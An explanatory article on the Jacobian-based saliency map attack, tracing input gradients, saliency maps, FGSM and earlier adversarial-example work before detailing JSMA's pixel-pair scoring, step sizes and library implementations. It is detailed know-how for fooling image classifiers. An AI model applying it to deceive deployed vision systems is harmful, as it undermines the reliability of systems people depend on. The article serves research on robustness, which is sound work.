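# Jacobian-based saliency map attacks: using a network's output gradients to choose which pixels to change

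## Input gradients and adversarial examples up to 2015

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a way to make a neural network misclassify an image by changing a small share of its pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) and tried it on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The altered images are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that a network misclassifies them while people still see the original class. The attack uses the network's Jacobian, a table of how fast each class's score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute this table because the network's outputs are differentiable functions of its inputs.

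Researchers were already using derivatives with respect to pixels in two ways when the attack appeared. Some displayed them as pictures to show which parts of an image a class score depends on. Others used them to find adversarial examples, usually by changing every pixel a little.

### From pixels to class probabilities

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one intensity per pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list, $x$, and returns one number for each class, so ten for digits.

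The notation here follows Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A stack of layers turns the pixels into logits $Z(x)$, raw class scores that can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits into class probabilities $F(x)$:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

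Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training finds the weights and biases, together written $\theta$, using a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ that measures the network's error on an image $x$ with correct class $y$. For classifiers the usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log F(x)_y$, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and bias, and the training program moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, while the images stay fixed.

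The input gradient of a class score, or of a loss, is the list of its derivatives with respect to every pixel, with the weights held fixed at their trained values. Ordinary training doesn't use these derivatives, but *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) points out that the backward pass that computes the weight derivatives can also compute them.

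Stacking the input gradients of all the outputs gives the Jacobian:

$$\nabla F(x) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The Jacobian of an MNIST classifier has one row for each of the 10 classes and one column for each of the 784 pixels, for a total of 7,840 entries. Row $j$ shows how the output for class $j$ changes with each pixel, and column $i$ shows how all ten outputs change when pixel $i$ gets brighter. Papernot and colleagues call this matrix the "forward derivative" and note that it differentiates the network's outputs with respect to the input features, whereas training differentiates a cost with respect to the parameters.

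The first departure matters for an attacker with a particular wrong answer in mind. With the cross-entropy loss, the input gradient works out as

$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{F_y}\,\nabla_x F_y$$

so it is one row of the Jacobian, rescaled. It shows how to make the correct class less probable. It does not separate the pixels that would raise the probability of a 9 from those that would raise the probability of a 7. An attacker can put the 9 in place of the correct class in the loss and get the row for 9, but that is still a single row.

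Because the probabilities always sum to 1, each column of $\nabla F$ sums to 0. If brightening a pixel raises the probability of one class, the combined probability of the others falls by the same amount. The columns of the logits' Jacobian need not sum to 0, so a brighter pixel can raise all ten logits together.

### Computing the Jacobian

The chain rule gives the derivatives layer by layer. Suppose that neuron $p$ in layer $k$ computes $f(W_{k,p} \cdot H_{k-1} + b_{k,p})$, where $H_{k-1}$ is the list of outputs of the layer before, $W_{k,p}$ the neuron's weights, $b_{k,p}$ its bias and $f$ its non-linear function. Its derivative with respect to pixel $i$ is then

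$$\frac{\partial H_{k,p}}{\partial x_i} = f'(W_{k,p} \cdot H_{k-1} + b_{k,p}) \times \left(W_{k,p} \cdot \frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Every term on the right is known once the previous layer has been calculated. Papernot and colleagues start at the first hidden layer and apply the rule until they reach the output, hence the word "forward". The rule requires the weights, biases and non-linear functions, but none of the training data.

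Computing the Jacobian of an image classifier takes more computation in forward mode than in reverse mode. Forward mode, as Baydin and colleagues describe it, sets the derivative of one input to 1 and all the others to 0, then pushes these values through the network to get the derivatives of every output with respect to that input. Each pass yields one column of the Jacobian, so an MNIST classifier needs 784 passes. Reverse mode, of which backpropagation is a special case, first runs the network normally and stores the intermediate values. It then puts a 1 at one output and 0 at the rest, works back to the inputs, and repeats this for each output, as *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) describes. Each backward pass yields one row, so ten passes yield the whole Jacobian.

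Baydin and colleagues estimate that computing the full Jacobian takes as much computation as $n \times c$ evaluations of the function in forward mode and $m \times c$ in reverse mode, where $n$ is the number of inputs, $m$ the number of outputs and $c$ a constant that is typically 2 to 3. For MNIST, that is roughly 1,600 to 2,400 evaluations in forward mode and 20 to 30 in reverse mode. Reverse mode is faster here but uses more memory, since it has to keep the intermediate values. Its speed advantage also shrinks as the number of classes grows. A classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, needs 1,000 backward passes for its full Jacobian, whereas the gradient of a single loss still needs only one.

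### What the first-order prediction assumes

An attacker wants to know what will happen to the outputs if the image changes from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The Jacobian gives an estimate:

$$F_j(x + \delta) \approx F_j(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

The formula gives the change in the output as the gradient times the change in the input, added up over the pixels. It assumes that the slope at the starting image holds over the whole step, and that the pixels act independently, so that changing one doesn't alter the effect of changing another. Both assumptions are true of a linear function. For a curved function they hold approximately when the step is short, and the more sharply the function bends, the shorter the step must be. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error when a single pixel can take any value in its range at half the local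 curvature times the number of colour channels. The error term grows with the square of the step length, so the bound is a hundred times smaller for a step a tenth as long.

Papernot and colleagues built a network small enough to plot in full. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron applies the logistic sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 0 and 1. They trained the network to round its two inputs and compute their logical AND, so 0.8 and 0.6 should give 1, and 0.7 and 0.3 should give 0. Because the network has one output, its Jacobian is a single row of two numbers.

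Their plot of the derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike along the line where the output switches from 0 to 1. The derivative is small where either input is close to 0. They picked two points near the spike: (1, 0.37), where the network outputs 0.11, and (1, 0.43), where it outputs 0.95. Both points round to (1, 0), whose AND is 0, so the second is an adversarial example. Increasing one input by 0.06 changed the network's answer but not the correct answer. The average slope between the points is 0.84 divided by 0.06, or 14. An attacker who starts at (1, 0.37) can tell from the derivative that the second input is worth changing, without testing other changes.

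The same small network shows how the prediction fails. Where the slope is 14, the formula predicts that raising the input by 0.2 will raise the output by 2.8, but the output never exceeds 1. The formula can just as easily underestimate a change. At (1, 0.1) the derivative is small, so the formula predicts that the second input hardly matters, but raising that input by a third of its range, to 0.43, flips the answer. An attack that changes pixels by large amounts relies on the derivative well outside the immediate neighbourhood it describes.

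### The size of a change, and the attacker's aims and knowledge

An adversarial example has to stay close to the original image, and "close" needs a definition. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the difference between the altered image and the original. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- The L0 size is the number of features that changed at all.
- The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
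- The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- The L-infinity size is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values differs. The measures can disagree completely about which of two changes is the larger, as three changes to a 784-pixel image show:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
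|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels go from 0 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.25 | 784 | 196 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Every pixel moves by 1/255 | 784 | 3.07 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

The four flipped pixels are the smallest change by L0 and the largest by L-infinity. The third change ties for the largest by L0, but no viewer would notice it. Carlini and Wagner write that no measure they use matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to name a best one. The choice still affects the attack, because a limit on L0 leads to a few large changes and a limit on L-infinity leads to many small ones.

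An attack can be targeted, aiming for one chosen wrong class, or untargeted, accepting any wrong class. Results for targeted attacks depend on which class is the target, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Papernot and colleagues also distinguish attacks by their starting point. Some attacks need no particular starting image and only have to produce an image that the network assigns to the target class. Nguyen and colleagues had done this in 2014 with "fooling images", meaningless patterns that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. The JSMA is designed for the case where the attacker must start from a given image of another class.

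Attacks also differ greatly in what the attacker knows. Papernot and colleagues rank attackers from those who have the network and its training data down to those who have only a collection of past inputs and outputs. The JSMA requires the second-highest level of knowledge, the network's architecture and weights. This white-box access lets the attacker compute the Jacobian. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as conservative and realistic, since a black-box attacker can train a substitute network, attack it, and try the resulting images on the real target.

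### Gradients as pictures

In December 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used input gradients to show which pixels a classifier's output depends on. The paper starts with a linear model, where the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$ and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a particular image, a linear function approximates the class score. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels.

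The procedure takes one backward pass per class. It computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, drops the sign, keeps the largest of the three channel values if the image is in colour, and displays the result as a greyscale picture called a saliency map. Bright spots mark pixels where a small change would move the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to coincide with the object, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where entrants had to draw a box around the object. They used the brightest parts of the map to seed a standard colour-segmentation program and drew the box around the region it returned. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which had trained on examples with boxes. The gradient therefore carried useful but incomplete information about the object's location, even though their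 network had trained only on class labels.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (Simonyan et al., 2013) used gradients to generate a typical picture of a class from scratch. It maximised the class's raw score, or logit, rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Pictures made by maximising the probability looked worse.

Simonyan and colleagues credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010 for a different kind of classifier. An attacker would have to change the saliency map in two ways. The map drops the sign of the derivative, which an attacker needs in order to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel. It also covers one class at a time, while an attacker with a target class needs that class to score higher than all the others.

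### The first adversarial examples for deep networks

People fooled classifiers long before deep learning. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers, one by Dalvi and colleagues and one by Lowd and Meek, that showed how to get messages past linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradient-based optimisation to fool classifiers. Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, including small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

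Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ assign a chosen label $l$ to an image $x$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition, the box constraint, keeps every one of them in the valid range. The middle condition is the awkward one, because a label either flips or does not, and so offers no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

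$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss falls smoothly as the network's output moves towards label $l$, so its gradient with respect to the input can guide the search. The constant $c$ controls how heavily the size of the change is penalised. For each value of $c$, the method solves the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. It searches over $c$ for a small change that still makes the network assign label $l$. Because the loss of a neural network is not convex, the result is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible change.

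The search succeeded on every image tried, for every network. It found changes, hardly detectable by eye, that made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, label a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". Over 64 such images, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons went from perfect accuracy on its training images to zero at an average change of 0.058 per pixel, which is an L2 size of about 1.6. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size, since random noise nearly twice as strong, at 0.1 per pixel, caused that network no errors. Even at a noise level of 1, where people could hardly read the digits, a network still got 51% of them right.

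They also found that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. They split the MNIST training set in half, trained a network on each half, and tested each with images made to fool the other. At the original strength, images made for the first network raised the second network's error rate from 2.1% on clean images to only 5.9%. When they scaled the same changes up to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate reached 43%, while random noise of that strength gave 2.7%. The two networks were therefore sensitive to some of the same directions, even though they shared no training images.

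"Intriguing properties of neural networks" does not establish why adversarial examples exist. It suggests that they sit in pockets of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. The paper also computes, for each of AlexNet's eight weight layers, an upper limit on how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. Small limits would have proved that no adversarial examples exist close to an image, but limits this large prove nothing either way.

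### The fast gradient sign method

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation and drew a much cheaper attack from it. Their argument starts with a linear model that multiplies the input $x$ by weights $w$. A change $\eta$ shifts the model's output by $w^T\eta$. Suppose no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$. The shift is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, so that $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $n$ pixels, the output shifts by

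$$w^T \eta = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit $\epsilon$ stays the same. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, the shift is 9.8, enough to lower a logistic classifier's confidence in the right answer from 99.9% to about 5%.

The arithmetic also explains why random noise is harmless. If each pixel moves randomly up or down by $\epsilon$, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is $\epsilon\,m\sqrt{n}$, which is smaller than the aligned shift by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. That factor is 28 for an MNIST image and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

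Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to it by design, because people choose components such as ReLU that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. So they approximated the loss by a linear function around the given image and applied the same solution. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

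One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of the derivative at each pixel, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative changes by exactly $\epsilon$. This form is untargeted because it raises the loss for the correct class without specifying which other class the network should predict. A targeted version computes the loss for a chosen target class and subtracts the step.

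The experiments included maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Test images | Network | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

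The values of ε are larger than one would expect for "imperceptible" changes. On an MNIST digit, a change of a quarter of the full pixel range is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and people can easily read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 figure refers to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 there is not a tenth of the brightness range. The paper's best-known illustration is a single image, reported without an error rate, in which GoogLeNet misclassifies a photograph of a panda. It uses an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

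For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change that moves no pixel by more than ε. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the images wrong when ε was 0.25. For deep networks the method trades quality for speed, and Carlini and Wagner stress that its inventors never meant it to find the smallest change. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 produces a change with an L2 size of 7, more than four times the average that Szegedy and colleagues needed on their small MNIST network.

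Szegedy and colleagues had tried training on adversarial examples, but running an L-BFGS search for each image made it slow. FGSM needs only one step, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples throughout training. They gave these examples the same weight as clean images. A maxout network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, down from 89.4% without adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher, which is consistent with the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancelling out. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

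Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with a series of smaller ones. At each step they moved every pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, clipped it to within ε of its original value, and recomputed the gradient at the new image. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, this basic iterative method fooled the classifier more often than one large step for ε below 48, and it distorted the images less.

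That improvement suggests the linear explanation is incomplete. If the loss were truly linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the small steps would end exactly where the single large one does. The advantage of recomputing the gradient therefore comes from curvature. But Goodfellow and colleagues also had evidence for linearity. As they moved one MNIST image along the FGSM direction, the logits followed nearly straight lines over long stretches, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with adversarial examples lying in small, scattered pockets. Linearity seems to explain well why one crude step works so often.

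Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They suspect superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of that class, so every image lies close to the region of every class. They also observe that networks are still far less robust than human vision. An attacker can use the gradient without knowing why it is effective.

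All these methods differentiate a single number, which is a class score for a saliency map and a loss for an attack. The attacks of Szegedy and Goodfellow also spread their changes over the whole image. Papernot and colleagues instead used the full Jacobian, which holds a separate gradient for each output. From it they computed an adversarial saliency map, which scores each pixel by its effect on the target class and on all the other classes, and then changed only the pixels that scored highest.

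## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, step by step

The attacker starts with an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly and chooses a wrong class $t$, the target class. The aim is to make the network predict $t$ while changing as few pixels as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j F_j(x + \delta) = t$$

Here $\|\delta\|_0$ is the L0 size. An exhaustive search for the smallest set of pixels is impractical even on small images. There are about 15.6 billion ways to pick 4 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, and the attacker would have to run the network on each one. Papernot and colleagues used a greedy search instead. Their attack uses the Jacobian to pick two pixels, changes them, and repeats the calculation on the altered image. It usually finds a small change, but not necessarily the smallest.

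### What the attacker needs

The JSMA is a white-box attack that needs the network's weights but not its training data. It is used on a network that has already been trained. The network must be feedforward, with signals passing from input to output without loops, and its non-linear functions must be differentiable. Differentiability is a mild requirement because training by backpropagation needs it too. The feedforward requirement excludes recurrent networks. Papernot and colleagues say the Jacobian calculation would need to be adapted for them.

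"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" ranks the JSMA's goal, making the network assign an input from one class to another chosen class, as the hardest of four. The easiest is to lower the network's confidence in its answer. The attack's general form accepts any desired output, so in principle it also applies to networks that don't classify. Some outputs may then be impossible to reach exactly, in which case the attacker would have to accept one that is close enough.

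### The loop

The attacker sets two numbers in advance. The step $\theta$ is the amount added to each chosen pixel (in the previous section the same letter stood for the network's weights). The distortion limit $\Upsilon$ is the largest percentage of pixels that the attack may change. The attacker also keeps a list $\Gamma$ of candidate pixels, which at first contains all of them. Each round then has five steps:

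1. Run the network on the current image. Stop if it predicts the target class, if the limit is reached, or if no candidates remain.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
3. Use it to score every pair of candidate pixels, and pick the pair with the highest score.
4. Add $\theta$ to both pixels, keeping their values between 0 and 1.
5. Remove from $\Gamma$ whichever of the two pixels now stands at 0 or 1, and begin the next round.

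The attack has to recompute the Jacobian in every round because the derivatives describe only the image they were computed on. The next choice is then based on the current image, but recomputing can't undo a bad step. After each change, the attack checks only the predicted class, not whether the target class's score rose. If the predicted class isn't the target, it picks another pair of pixels.

### Scoring a single pixel

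The adversarial saliency map turns the Jacobian's ten numbers per pixel into one score. Papernot and colleagues first define it for single pixels. For an attacker who brightens pixels, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$S^+(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

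The formula uses the derivative of the target class's output, which measures how fast that output changes as the pixel gets brighter, and the sum of the same derivatives for all the other classes. The top line gives a score of zero to any pixel that, when brightened, would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Any other pixel's score is the product of the target's derivative and the absolute value of the sum.

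The attack uses both tests because the classifier picks the class with the largest output. Raising the target class's output doesn't help if brightening the pixel raises the correct class's output even faster, and lowering the other classes' outputs doesn't help if the target's output falls with them.

The same reasoning gives a map for an attacker who darkens pixels, with both tests reversed:

$$S^-(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} < 0 \\[2ex] \left| \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \right| \cdot \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

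A derivative gives the effect of a small increase, so a small decrease has the opposite effect. A pixel is worth darkening if brightening it would lower the target class's output and raise the output of the rest. No pixel can have a positive score on both the brightening and darkening maps, and many score zero on both because brightening them would move the target and the other classes in the same direction. The original attack uses one map for the whole run, so it only brightens or only darkens.

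Multiplying the two quantities gives a single score for comparing pixels, but it favors pixels whose two quantities are similar in size. A pixel with a target derivative of 5 and an other-class sum of −5 scores 25, while one with 9 and −1 scores only 9, although the difference between the two quantities is 10 in both cases. Papernot and colleagues describe a high score as a sign that a pixel raises the target, lowers the other classes, or does both. The product is stricter than that, because a pixel that has a large effect on the target can still score low if it barely lowers the other classes. For example, a pixel with 100 and −0.01 scores 1 and ranks below a pixel with 2 and −2, which scores 4, even though the first would raise the target fifty times as fast. The attacker doesn't need this balance, since the target only has to overtake the largest of the other outputs.

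### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

Very few single pixels pass both tests, which is the reason Papernot and colleagues give for scoring pixels two at a time. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, attribute this to the sum over the other classes, which often has the wrong sign and sets the score to zero. With ten classes, that sum has nine terms, and a brighter pixel can raise most of the logits at once.

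For a pair of pixels $p$ and $q$, the attack adds up their derivatives before it applies the tests. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner, with logits $Z$ as the outputs,

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

So $\alpha$ estimates what brightening both pixels does to the target, and $\beta$ what it does to all the other classes together. The attack chooses

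$$(p^*, q^*) = \arg\max_{(p,q)} \left(-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_{pq} > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \beta_{pq} < 0$$

To darken pixels, it requires $\alpha < 0$ and $\beta > 0$ instead and maximises the same product.

Within a pair, one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels that both fail alone:

| | Target derivative | Sum of the other classes | Result when brightened |
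|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | Fails, because the other classes rise |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | Fails, because the target falls |
| Both together | α = 4.5 | β = −5.9 | Passes with a score of 26.55 |

The example also shows how strict the single-pixel tests are. The first pixel is an excellent one to brighten, because it raises the target by 5 and the nine other digits by a total of 0.1, or about 0.01 each. The single-pixel map still gives it a score of zero, the same as a pixel that has no effect.

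An MNIST image has $784 \times 783 / 2 = 306{,}936$ pairs of pixels. For each pair, the attack only adds and multiplies derivatives it already has, so it doesn't have to run the network again. Larger groups could compensate for more flaws, but their number grows quickly with group size, to about 80 million for groups of three. On large photographs, there are too many even of pairs. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the computation in each round as proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of pixels.

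For colour images, the attack treats each of a pixel's three colour values as a separate feature. Carlini and Wagner point out that changing one pixel can therefore count as up to three changes, and they doubt that this is a meaningful way to limit an attacker. Treating the values separately also enlarges the search, since a CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values, which form about 4.7 million pairs.

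### The step, the limit and the list of candidates

Papernot and colleagues set $\theta$ to +1 for brightening and −1 for darkening. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of that size always takes a pixel to the end of its range. They chose +1 to change as few pixels as possible, because smaller steps led the attack to change more of them.

A smaller step changes more pixels but reduces the L2 size, or Euclidean length, of the overall change. Wiyatno and Xu tested a variant of the attack that can brighten or darken pixels and accepts any wrong class. With full steps, it changed an average of 14.9 pixels per MNIST image, for an L2 size of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and no pixel allowed to move by more than 0.5, it changed 31.5 pixels, but the L2 size fell to 1.71.

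The distortion limit fixes the number of rounds. As each round changes two pixels, an MNIST image allows

$$\text{max\_iter} = \left\lfloor \frac{784 \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor$$

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down. In their main experiment Papernot and colleagues used a limit of 14.5%, which gives 56 rounds and at most 112 changed pixels. They picked this value after finding that higher limits barely raised the success rate. A limit is necessary in any case, because an attacker who could repaint the whole image could simply draw the target digit.

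With a full step, every chosen pixel reaches the end of its range and leaves the list of candidates. The search therefore has slightly fewer pairs to check each round, falling from 306,936 in the first to 305,371 in the second. The attack also never reverses a change, even if a later one makes it unnecessary. Papernot and colleagues call this a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking" because it makes the choice that looks best at each step and keeps it. An attacker could restore the changed pixels one by one at the end to see which of them the wrong answer depends on, but the published algorithm doesn't include this step.

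The score also does not account for how far a pixel can still move. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, while a pixel at 0 can rise by 1, yet both get the same score if their derivatives are equal. If the slopes stayed constant, fully brightening the first pixel would have about a tenth of the effect of fully brightening the second. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) proposed multiplying the derivatives by the remaining room. The omission does little harm on MNIST, where most pixels are blank or full ink, but photographs have many intermediate values.

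The pseudocode leaves some cases open, and programmers have handled them differently. The original algorithm starts with every pixel on the list, including white pixels that can't get brighter, so it can waste a round on them. CleverHans, a widely used open-source library of attacks, removes these pixels before the first round. It also removes both chosen pixels after every round, whatever the step size. This makes no difference with a full step, but with a step of 0.1, CleverHans can change each pixel only once, by 0.1, whereas the original algorithm can return to it until it reaches 1. In its darkening mode, CleverHans also has a sign error that makes it subtract the negative step, which brightens the pixels.

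By default, Torchattacks, a similar library for PyTorch, changes at most 10% of the features, while CleverHans can change all of them. Torchattacks also offers an untargeted mode, although the JSMA needs a target to compute its map. This mode targets the next class in numerical order, regardless of how hard it is to reach, so an attack on a 3 aims for a 4. The pseudocode also doesn't specify what to do when no pair passes both tests. Wiyatno and Xu's variant stops in that case.

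These details affect what a published result means. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) warn that measurements made with different implementations aren't comparable, since a network may appear robust only because the attack code is weak.

### Why the attack differentiates logits

Papernot and colleagues write their maps in terms of the class probabilities $F$, but their code uses the logits $Z$. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F. The choice changes the attack greatly because most of the method described so far has no effect when the outputs are probabilities.

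Since the probabilities sum to 1, each pixel's derivatives across all the classes sum to 0. Moving the target's term to the other side gives

$$\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}$$

Adding this up over two pixels gives $\beta_{pq} = -\alpha_{pq}$, and the score becomes

$$-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq} = \alpha_{pq}^2$$

For a single pixel, the score is likewise the square of the target derivative. The test on the other classes is now redundant. The pair search is also redundant because $\alpha_{pq}$ is the sum of the two pixels' target derivatives, so the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest ones. The attack can find them by searching 784 derivatives instead of 306,936 pairs. One pixel can offset another's unwanted effects only when the attack uses logits, because only logits can all rise together.

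Papernot and colleagues preferred logits because the softmax produces "extreme derivative values", which they say make the map less accurate. The size of these values follows from the derivatives of the softmax, which *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) works out step by step:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial Z_i} = F_i(1 - F_i), \qquad \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial Z_n} = -F_i F_n \quad (n \neq i)$$

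Combining these with the chain rule gives the target's derivative with respect to a pixel:

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t \left[ (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

A well-trained digit classifier may give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the target less than one in a million. The factor $F_t$ then shrinks every derivative a millionfold. As the attack raises the target's probability, the same derivatives become hundreds of thousands of times larger.

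This argument for logits is weaker than it seems, because the factor $F_t$ is the same for every pixel and the attack only compares pixels within one round, so the factor cannot change their order. It causes trouble when the target's probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which makes every score zero. This happens on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes the logits very large. On ordinary networks the evidence favours probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu attacked an undefended MNIST network, using the easiest target class for each image, and the probability version changed 17.9 pixels on average while the logit version changed 52.0.

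The terms inside the brackets suggest a reason. The probability derivative weights each rival class by its current probability, $F_k$, so it depends mainly on the target's strongest rivals. The logit score weights all rivals equally. Combey and colleagues describe an image for which the first three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 and the rest have zero. An attacker who wants the second class needs to beat only the first, but the logit score gives the derivatives of the third and later classes just as much weight.

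This can cause errors in both directions. The attack can reject a useful pixel. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a pixel that would raise the target logit from 10 to 20 and the sum of the other logits from −100 to −80. The attack rejects this pixel even if the whole rise in the sum comes from one class whose logit goes from −40 to −20. That class has practically no chance of winning before or after the change.

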